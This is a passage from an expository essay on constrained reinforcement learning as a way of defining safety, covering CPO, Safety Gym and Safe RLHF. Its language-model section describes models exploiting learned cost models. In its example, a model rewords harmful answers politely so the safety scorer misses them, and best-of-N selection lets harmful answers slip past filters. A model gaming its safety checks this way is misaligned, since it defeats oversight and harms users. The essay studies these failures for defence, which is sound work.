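The risk limit applies to each run of 16 steps. At 10 per cent per run, the chance of at least one error in ten independent runs is 65 per cent. The method gives no guarantee in advance, so the user has to estimate the risk of a finished policy by testing it. A thousand runs are enough to check a risk of 10 per cent, since they should produce about 80 to 120 errors, but they are far too few to estimate the risk of an explosion that happens once in 100,000 runs. The learner discovers errors by making them, so it needs a simulator if the errors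 are serious.

The errors in the experiment are much milder than the explosion described in the introduction. The cost is 1 for a tank level of 0.76 and also for a level high enough to flood the building. Only the first error in a run counts. This makes the cost easy to record, but it measures harm well only if all errors are about equally bad.

### Staff hours and tax law

Constrained reinforcement learning also had uses unrelated to safety. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that IBM built for New York State's tax department, which started using it in December 2009. The system recommends an action for each taxpayer who owes money, such as a letter, a phone call, a warrant or a levy (the seizure of money or property). The reward is the amount collected over time.

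The system has to learn how taxpayers respond to these actions. Abe and colleagues typically trained it on about a million historical records, covering a couple of hundred thousand taxpayers and about 200 features of each case. The constraints are on staff hours. The department estimated from past data how long each action takes and set the hours available in each office. The call centre had 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls at 0.14 hours each if the staff did nothing else.

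Abe and colleagues cite Altman's 1993 INRIA report on constrained Markov decision processes as the standard formulation but depart from it. The standard model lets a policy exceed its budget at one time and make up for it later, but an office cannot use working hours before they are available. The system therefore limits the total hours that its actions across all taxpayers need at any given time. The team assumed that the mix of cases stays roughly stable, which let them solve a linear program at each round of learning. The unknowns are the numbers of cases of each type that receive each action, much like the miles of road in Arizona.

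The system handles legal limits differently, using a catalogue of about 300 legal and business rules to determine which actions are allowed for each taxpayer. One rule forbids a levy unless the department has a completed warrant. As with the limit on a transmitter's peak power, the system removes forbidden actions before it optimises, so it cannot offset an illegal levy with legal ones elsewhere.

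The state forecast a gain of about $100 million over three years, assuming an improvement of a few percentage points. Abe and colleagues compared policies before deployment by reweighting historical records to estimate what the new policy would have collected. They also tested the method on data from charity mailings and a department store. In both cases, including the limits during learning eventually produced better results than applying them only when choosing actions. On the charity data, the final difference was about 4 per cent of the reward under the original policy.

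The costs in this system measure the burden on the department. A levy takes 0.09 hours of staff time, less than a phone call, so it has the lower cost even though it affects the person who owes the money far more. Any protection for that person has to come from the rules about which actions are allowed.

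## Robots and simulated agents: safety defined as a cost budget

The tax department could list forbidden actions before its system learned anything. That is hard for a robot whose actions are motor commands, because the same command can be harmless in open space and dangerous next to a person. The designer can instead assign a cost to each bad event and limit the total, as Geibel and Wysotzki did for their feed tank. Two papers, from 2017 and 2019, did much to make this the usual definition of safety for robots that learn.

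### Small steps within a limit

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues give the example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself, the plant or people working nearby. They wanted a robot to stay within its cost budget throughout training. Multiplier methods like Borkar's don't guarantee this, because the multiplier rises only after costs have exceeded the budget.

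Their algorithm, CPO, trains a neural network to choose the robot's actions and changes it a little at a time. Each update uses data from the current policy, πₖ, to pick a new policy, π. The limit applies to the new policy, which has not run yet, so CPO has to estimate its cost from the old policy's data. It does this with the cost advantage A_D(x, a), the extra future cost of taking action a once in state x and then going back to πₖ, compared with following πₖ all along. A_R(x, a) is the same quantity for reward. The update is then:

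maximise E[ A_R(x, a) ]

subject to D(πₖ) + E[ A_D(x, a) ] / (1 − β) ≤ V

and average difference between π and πₖ ≤ κ

The states x come from the old policy's runs and the actions a from the new policy. D is the expected discounted total cost, here without the factor 1 − β used earlier. Suppose the old policy has an expected cost of 8, the budget V is 10 and β is 0.995. Dividing by 1 − β multiplies by 200, so the new policy's actions may add at most 2/200 = 0.01 to the cost per step on average.

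The estimate does not account for a new policy taking the robot to different states. A robot that learns to run faster may reach places it never reached under the old policy. The last constraint therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that the robot visits similar states under both.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost can exceed the budget by at most √(2κ) β m / (1 − β)², where m is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With the values from their experiments, κ = 0.01 and β = 0.995, this is about 5,600 times m. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so with a budget of 10 the bound is uninformative once m exceeds about 0.034. The bound also assumes exact advantages, which the algorithm must estimate from samples. The case for CPO as a practical method therefore depends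 mostly on its experiments.

### Circles, apples and bombs

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point that slides on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip. For the point robot, the circle is 30 units across and the strip is 5 units wide. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages the robot from leaving the strip. In the Gather task, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

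| Robot and task | Cost of 1 for each | Budget per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | step outside the strip | 5 | 50–65 |
| Ant, Circle | step outside the strip | 10 | 500 |
| Humanoid, Circle | step outside the strip | 10 | 1,000 |
| Point, Gather | bomb | 0.1 | 15 |
| Ant, Gather | bomb | 0.2 | 500 |

A budget of 0.1 allows the point robot to hit about one bomb in every ten runs, a rate few owners would accept if the bombs were real.

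CPO kept costs close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point robot. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training, but its costs spiked earlier, most visibly when the ant learned to run. Starting with a very high multiplier kept the point robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. In the Circle task, the ant had very high costs with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

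In all but one task, Achiam and colleagues added a second network's prediction of imminent danger to the cost, and they judged the methods by the combined total. Without that prediction, CPO still nearly met the original limits.

The researchers wrote these cost functions themselves. They could easily measure the costs because the simulator tracks the position of every object. A robot arm in a factory would need a sensor or an observer to detect that it had hit someone.

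### The case for constraints

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the CPO algorithm a landmark. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI (2019), proposed more broadly that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, whatever the algorithm. Exploration is dangerous because an agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try harmful things. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move from simulators to the real world, since interactions between people and AI are hard to simulate.

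Their main argument starts from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A designer who uses only a reward must balance the value of the task against a penalty for going near a hazard, and no calculation made before training converts a safety requirement into the right penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. A constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly.

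Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing the cost further brings no benefit, and that a budget can represent this point. They conjecture that costs kept separate from the reward would be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little help with another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge an objection from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from human data, since these methods can learn costs as well as rewards. This would help with harms that are hard to define by hand, but the learned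 cost could also be wrong.

Both papers rely on Altman for the framework. Achiam and colleagues cite the 1999 monograph for the constrained model and as a thorough review of the theory. They call the model "standard and well-studied". Ray and colleagues cite the monograph for constrained learning in general and call the constrained model the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy the constraints. They also cite it when mentioning work in which people label states as safe or unsafe. Neither paper cites Altman on how to choose a cost or a budget.

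Both papers' references to the book mistakenly include the serial number of *Operations Research Letters*, the journal that published Haviv's objection, *On constrained Markov decision processes*. Reference software probably confused the two nearly identical titles.

### Safety Gym

To test their proposal, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robots are a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo". The dangers include hazard zones marked on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 to every other step.

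In the experiments, one cost covered all the dangers, so a step in a hazard zone counted the same as a step in contact with a gremlin. The designer also decides what counts as unsafe. The robot can hit the vase in the easier version of the goal task at no cost, but hitting a vase in the harder version has a cost.

Ray and colleagues leave the simulator's cost budget to the designer. In their own experiments, they allowed an expected cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They also tracked the average cost per step over all of training. A point robot that averaged a cost of 25 per episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps in its 10 million steps of training.

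OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods cannot do this if they neither model the environment nor store past experience, because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

The 2019 experiments compared CPO with simple multiplier versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table averages the results over 18 environments and sets the scores of unconstrained PPO to 1. "Excess cost" is how far the average cost per episode was over budget at the end of training.

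| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple multiplier methods came close to meeting the budget, while CPO missed it in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, point out that this contradicted the earlier result. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments were harder. They had also left out the network that predicts danger. They tuned each method by hand and used only three random seeds, but the later benchmark *GUARD* (2023) also found multiplier methods safer than CPO and its relatives.

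The multiplier methods lost most of the reward in meeting the budget. On the Doggo environments, PPO with a multiplier stayed near the budget but earned almost no reward.

### One average, different dangers

An expected budget of 25 can permit very different behaviour. For example, a warehouse robot might have runs of 10,000 steps and incur a cost of 1 for each contact with a person. One policy touches someone 25 times in every run. Another causes no contact in 99 runs out of 100 and 2,500 contacts in the remaining one, perhaps because it pins someone against a shelf. Both average 25 per run. Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes limit the total cost of each episode to 1,000, but a robot could still meet the budget if it spent one episode in forty entirely in contact with a hazard and incurred no cost in the others.

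Real results can also look different in the average and in the worst runs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported that ordinary multipliers overshoot and oscillate. They made the multiplier respond to how far the cost is over budget at the moment and how fast it is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess. *Saute RL* (2022) includes a comparison on Safety Gym's car task, using data from training:

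| Method | Average cost per run | Exceeded in at most 10% of runs | Exceeded in at most 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Stooke and colleagues' multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Stooke and colleagues' multiplier reduced the average cost by about a third compared with no constraint, but made the worst 1 per cent of runs worse. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, did far better. But at most 1 per cent of its runs account for its entire average cost of 0.22, so those runs must have averaged at least 22.

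### Limits on runs, tails and states

McMahan and Zhu (2023) argue in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's expected safety does not reassure someone who is harmed. They compare the problem to fuel: "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Their alternative, an anytime constraint, requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. They prove that an optimal policy under an expected budget can violate this constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the expected budget until no run goes over it is also a poor remedy, because the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

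Ray and colleagues had already noted that the constrained framework allows other limits. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run exceeds the budget. A tail constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5 per cent. This average is called conditional value at risk. A state-wise constraint sets a separate limit in every state. The next table applies several limits to the two warehouse policies and to a third that causes 40 contacts in one run out of ten and none in the others.

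| Limit | 25 contacts in every run | 2,500 in one run of 100 | 40 in one run of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 25 | met (25) | met (25) | met (4) |
| At most 5% of runs above 25 | met (0%) | met (1%) | broken (10%) |
| Worst 5% of runs average at most 25 | met (25) | broken (500) | broken (40) |
| No run above 25 | met | broken | broken |
| No contact in any state | broken | broken | broken |

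The chance constraint allows the policy with the worst accident and forbids the one with the lowest average cost, because it depends only on how many runs exceed the budget and not on how far they exceed it. The tail constraint accounts for the size of the excess.

Costs in this example are never negative, so if even one contact is unacceptable, the designer can set the expected budget to zero. But with continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier that enforces this budget, as with the transmitter that was not allowed to cause any interference.

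State-wise methods can work when the designer knows enough about the environment. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), one such method took no unsafe actions in a Safety Gym task, while CPO and two multiplier methods took some as they learned. To use the method, the researchers divided the floor into a 50-by-50 grid.

The right kind of limit depends on the harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, discusses drones that work with a communication network. The drones must avoid collisions in every state, a battery reserve applies to a whole mission, and a limit on network delay may be statistical.

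### What stricter limits cost to compute

Expected constraints have a computational advantage that helps explain their popularity. If the model is known and has finitely many states and actions, a linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the problem is NP-hard with chance constraints or with limits that every run must meet. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Expected constraints lose their advantage if the policy may not randomise, because the problem is then NP-hard even with one constraint.

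A delivery robot can keep its average energy use within its battery's capacity and still run out of power on most runs. Say the battery holds 10 units of energy, and the robot can do three errands, which use 6, 5 and 5 units and are worth 7, 5 and 5. If no run may use more than 10 units, the best choice is the two smaller errands, worth 10 in total. If only the average must stay within 10, the robot can always do the large errand and add a small one with probability 0.8. This plan is worth 11 on average and uses an average of 6 + 4 = 10 units, but four runs in five need 11 units, so the battery runs out.

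The average limit makes planning easy, because the robot can take errands in order of value per unit of energy and toss a coin to decide whether to do the last one. Under the strict limit, the planner has to find the best combination of errands that fits, which is the knapsack problem. With 50 errands there are more than a thousand trillion combinations. Faster methods exist when the energy figures are small whole numbers, and McMahan and Zhu use a similar idea to solve problems whose costs can be written with few digits.

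McMahan's main result is a polynomial-time method that achieves at least the best value possible within the cost limit, provided the method itself may exceed that limit slightly. It works for expected, chance and every-run constraints, and for combinations of a fixed number of them. At each step, the planner chooses an action and divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. For an expected constraint, the step's cost plus the probability-weighted average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget. Chong and colleagues adjusted the limit in a similar way in their reply to Haviv. McMahan rounds the budgets so that there are few enough to check.

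A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With one constraint, McMahan's bound on the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 64, and halving the permitted overrun multiplies it by 8. For a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings, the result mainly shows that stricter limits are feasible in principle.

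### Budget methods in 2025 and 2026

New papers, such as *SGPC* (2026), still define safety as an expected cumulative cost below a threshold. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with this definition, credits it to Altman and describes multipliers as the typical solution method. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that multiplier methods dominate among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment, and that formal safety guarantees remain difficult.

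Researchers are still trying to stop the multiplier from oscillating. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The method reduces oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on real robots. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a term that steadies both the multiplier and the policy. Costs then fall to the safety threshold much faster, but training takes nearly three times as long as with a standard multiplier method.

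Other work replaces the average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes tail measures as a way to account for rare, costly runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to a limit on the probability that a run goes over budget. Counting these runs gives little information when the limit is strict. In batches of 30 episodes, the size Ray and colleagues used for the point and car robots, a policy that goes over budget once in a thousand runs would do so in only about 3 batches out of 100. Estimates of the tail average have the same weakness, because they use only the few worst runs.

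Tangri and Calliess use the mean and standard deviation of the cost across all runs instead. With these, Cantelli's inequality limits how often the cost can go far above its mean, whatever its distribution. To guarantee that at most 1 per cent of runs have a cost above 25, the mean must be at least 9.95 standard deviations below 25. If the standard deviation is 2, the mean can be no higher than 5.1. If costs were known to follow a normal distribution, a mean of 20.3 would be low enough. The method may therefore give up reward to protect against cost distributions that never occur.

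In tests on three benchmark environments, their method was the only one that reliably kept the probability of going over budget below its limit. The theory is weaker, because it doesn't guarantee that any given update produces a policy that meets the limit.

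## Language models: a cost learned from human judgments

Safety Gym's simulator can record every contact with a hazard, but a person has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the constrained model and replaces the measured cost with a neural network's prediction of those judgments. It cites Altman's monograph for the general framework.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train the language models behind chatbots. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised answer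 is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Safe RLHF therefore collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and trains a model on each.

### How the cost model learns

The crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation. The categories come from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgments about chatbot answers. The crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained the cost model.

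For each pair of responses, let y₁ be the one that people ranked as more harmful. Write d(y) for the cost model's score, and let s be +1 if people labelled the response harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(d(y₁) − d(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ d(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ d(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

The first term is small when the more harmful response has a much higher score. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that scores zero and lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful.

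A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the constrained Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the whole cost arrives with the last token. The training problem is

maximise E[r(y)] subject to E[d(y)] ≤ V

where r is the reward model's score and the expectation covers both prompts and responses. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget, with the update

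log λ ← log λ + αλ(D − V)

where D is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. This works like the multiplier update in Borkar's algorithm, except that the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to satisfy the constraint. They then constrained only the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version.

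Dai and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from Alpaca-7B, a small model far weaker than current ones. In each of three rounds, the team collected judgments, trained both scoring models and trained the language model. V was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The team tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100 per unit of cost, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier.

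### A predicted cost compared with packet delay

Packet delay is measured in milliseconds, which mean the same thing at every switch, but a unit of the cost model's score is harder to interpret. If the scores fit the labels well, σ(d) is the probability that a labeller would call the response harmful. This is 50 per cent at a score of 0, about 95 per cent at 3 and about 5 per cent at −3. The score therefore mostly reflects how likely people are to object, and is a poor measure of how much damage the response could do. An insult that every labeller would call harmful could score as high as working instructions for a weapon. The rankings add some information about severity, but they only compare responses to the same prompt.

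Human judgments of safety are less consistent than measurements of packet delay, on which two engineers with synchronised clocks will agree. The crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53 per cent of the time, although the team had chosen them for their judgment. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who were kept had each matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers in a test. Separating the two questions improved agreement, which was only 61.65 per cent when people gave a single overall preference. Disagreement among labellers also limits how accurate any cost model can be. The three cost models ranked 74 to 76 per cent of test pairs correctly and matched 85 to 96 per cent of the safety labels.

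A network operator can check a delay afterwards from the time stamps. Rereading a chatbot's answer only produces another judgment of what it might lead to, and if someone uses the answer to hurt a person weeks later, the developer may never find out. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) handles this mathematically by assuming that an unknown true cost function underlies people's comparisons. This makes proofs possible, but nobody can look up the true cost of a response to check the prediction.

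### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

A delay can never be less than zero, so one fast packet can make up for only a limited amount of lateness elsewhere. The cost model's scores have no lower limit, so a very safe answer can offset several harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second response is still harmful.

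With only these two scores, two thirds of all responses could be harmful without the average exceeding zero. A limit of −3 would still allow 47 per cent to be harmful. Safe answers given to other people do not help the person who receives a harmful one, whereas an ATM contract protected each user's own session.

Peng and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They started with a language model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

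Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost d with max(d, 0) before averaging. A response with a cost of −10 then counts as zero and cannot offset positive costs. In the example, the average becomes 2.5, which is over the limit. If the limit on this new average is zero, the language model meets it only if it never produces a response with a positive cost.

There may be no finite multiplier that enforces this limit, as with the transmitter that was not allowed to cause any interference. RePO instead uses a penalty that only rises, up to a cap. It also splits each batch of responses into safe ones, which train the language model only to be more helpful, and unsafe ones, which train it on a combination of reward and penalised cost.

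The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The first two columns of results come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, and the last column comes from judgments by GPT-4, a separate language model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
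| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's average cost well below zero, but 23 per cent of its responses were still unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO reduced this to 9 per cent without making the model less helpful. GPT-4 judged every version much less favourably, partly because it assessed answers to a mostly different set of prompts. RePO changes how the cost model's scores enter the constraint but does not correct any errors in them.

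*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison between whole cost distributions. For every cost level, the method pushes the language model to keep the share of responses above that level no larger than in a reference distribution. Very safe responses then cannot make up for extra harmful ones, though the result depends on the reference distribution.

### Errors in the cost model

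Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored that answer as unsafe, as it did a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

They also argue that ranking itself can push a safe response's score above zero, because the response may be the more harmful of two safe ones. This would hold if each label counted only once, since five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the comparisons could outweigh the labels. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair includes both of its labels, so a response's label counts once for each comparison it is in. If the highest-scoring of several safe responses has a score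 of zero, each comparison pushes the score up with a force of at most one half, and the matching label pushes it down with a force of one half. The score therefore ends up below zero if the scores are free to fit the data.

The test results are stronger evidence. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe but not ranked. They then applied both cost models to 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF language model and had human experts check the ones that passed.

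| Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed safe by experts | Found unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older cost model therefore rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the older model scored 0.07 on the same language model's answers, compared with 0.91 for the new cost model. The older model's figures are far worse than the accuracy Dai and colleagues reported on their own data. One possible reason is that a cost model does badly on text unlike its training examples. The new cost model also had an advantage on the 1,000 prompts because the same team collected both its training data and the test.

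Passing harmful answers is a more dangerous error than rejecting safe ones, which mostly reduces helpfulness. For each of the two cost models, about 9 per cent of the responses it passed were harmful.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on max(average cost − V, 0). This penalty resembles RePO's but averages the costs before applying the max. For costs of −10 and 5, the penalty is zero, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their language model had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59 per cent for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness.

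### Optimisation can favour the errors

A cost model can become less accurate because of the training it guides, whereas a slow clock stays equally slow however an operator schedules the packets. Suppose a cost model flags 95 per cent of openly harmful answers, but only 10 per cent of harmful answers in polite, technical language, and never flags a safe one. The developer requires that at most 2 per cent of the language model's answers be flagged.

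| Per 1,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Politely harmful | 10 | 90 |
| Flagged by the cost model | 86.5 | 18.5 |
| Predicted harm | 8.65% | 1.85% |
| True harm | 10% | 10% |

Training reduces the predicted harm by almost four fifths, which brings it within the limit, but true harm is still five times the limit. The language model has only changed how it words its harmful answers, shifting towards wordings that the cost model is less likely to detect. The cost model detects each kind of answer at the same rate as before, but its overall detection rate has fallen from 86.5 to 18.5 per cent.

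Related evidence comes from systems that generate several answers and choose one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to this stage and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a system that removes answers a safety model considers unsafe and returns the one with the highest reward. Such a system can often return a harmful answer even when the filter's average error is tiny. If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer, the system returns a harmful one 63 per cent of the time when it chooses from 100 answers and 99 per cent when it chooses from 500.

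Wachi and colleagues then tested language models on 714 adversarial prompts. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers that got through the filter rose from 9.1 per cent with one candidate answer to 13.4 per cent with 256. With a newer reward model, it fell to 6.8 per cent. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the answers that passed. Optimisation therefore does not always make a learned limit less reliable.

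Collecting new judgments can correct some of the drift during training. In Safe RLHF, researchers collected them in each round, and from the second round they also wrote prompts designed to make the latest model misbehave. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining of reward models in simulation. The language model exploited the reward model's errors less with each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

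### Budgets that allow for error

Even with a perfect cost model, a developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allow for this by training against a deliberately pessimistic estimate and then testing the finished language model on prompts held back from training. The model passes if

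average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ V

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the confidence required. For 90 per cent confidence, t is about 1.28. If the standard deviation is 10 and there are 4,000 responses, the average has to be at least 0.2 below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials at this confidence level, the method never returned a language model that exceeded the limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of no failures in 30 trials. In single runs with stricter limits of −7, −9 and −12, the new method met all three and Safe RLHF met only −7. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

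The guarantee covers only the cost model's score, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms that fix the zero point. Adding 5 to every score would not change this kind of training loss, so a limit of zero does not correspond to any fixed level of harm.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) used costs that are easier to interpret. Han trained a model that answers questions about images, and a separate scorer estimated the probability that a response helps with a harmful request and the probability that it refuses a legitimate one. Averaging each probability over responses gives a rate, and Han set a budget of 10 per cent for each rate. If the scorer's average is too high by b and the multiplier settles between its lower and upper limits, the true rate is b below the budget.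 If the scorer's average were instead 3 percentage points too low, a budget of 10 per cent would lead to a true rate of 13 per cent.

A scorer that overestimates can also cause problems. One scorer's estimate of the refusal rate on legitimate requests was 18 per cent, when the labelled rate was 2 per cent. Subtracting the 16-point error from the 10 per cent budget gives a target of −6 per cent, which no model can reach. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, and the growing pressure not to refuse worked against the limit on harm.

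Han corrected the scores with labels from a stronger language model. About 200 labels for each cost reduced the error to around one point. The labelled responses had to come from all stages of training because the error in the harm score changed along the way. The score was 24 points too low early on, but its average error over the whole run was almost zero.

The training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, caused a second problem. For a harmful request, a response with harm probability p has a combined score of 1 − (1 + λ)p when the penalty is the raw probability times the multiplier λ. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ. The multiplier can then rise without affecting the language model. Han used a version that rescales reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

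With both corrections, the budget reduced harmful responses to 4.8 per cent on 1,037 adversarial prompts, compared with 7.6 per cent with uncorrected scores and 8.9 per cent with standard GRPO and no budget. The model refused at most 2 per cent of 400 harmless requests. On HADES, a benchmark not used in training, harmful responses fell from 28.9 to 12.8 per cent. With another scorer, tightening the budget from 20 to 10 to 5 per cent lowered the harm rate from 12.0 to 7.6 to 6.5 per cent, although the model had not yet met the tightest budget when training stopped.

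These harm rates come from a language model that judged only the text of each exchange. Another judge that also saw the images was stricter. For one model trained with corrected scores and a 10 per cent budget, the text-only judge gave a harm rate of 7.1 per cent and the other gave 12.6 per cent. A human annotator labelled 200 responses from across the experiments, and extrapolating from those labels gave 8.2 per cent.

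## How far the book's origin explains the budget picture of safety

Han's limits on harmful answers have the same form as the delay bound Lazar studied in 1983, although Han needed a scorer to estimate harm, which can't be timed like delay. Altman's monograph appeared between Lazar's work and Han's, and there are three plausible accounts of what it contributed.

The book may partly explain the budget picture of safety because researchers who learn the model from it also learn its assumptions. Altman's theorems assume that the cost functions and limits are known, and in a communication network a contract could specify them. A researcher who makes the same assumption about safety may never ask who could set the cost of an insult or an injury.

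The model is also neutral about what counts as harm. Its theorems hold for almost any cost function, so the book isn't to blame if a researcher picks a poor measure.

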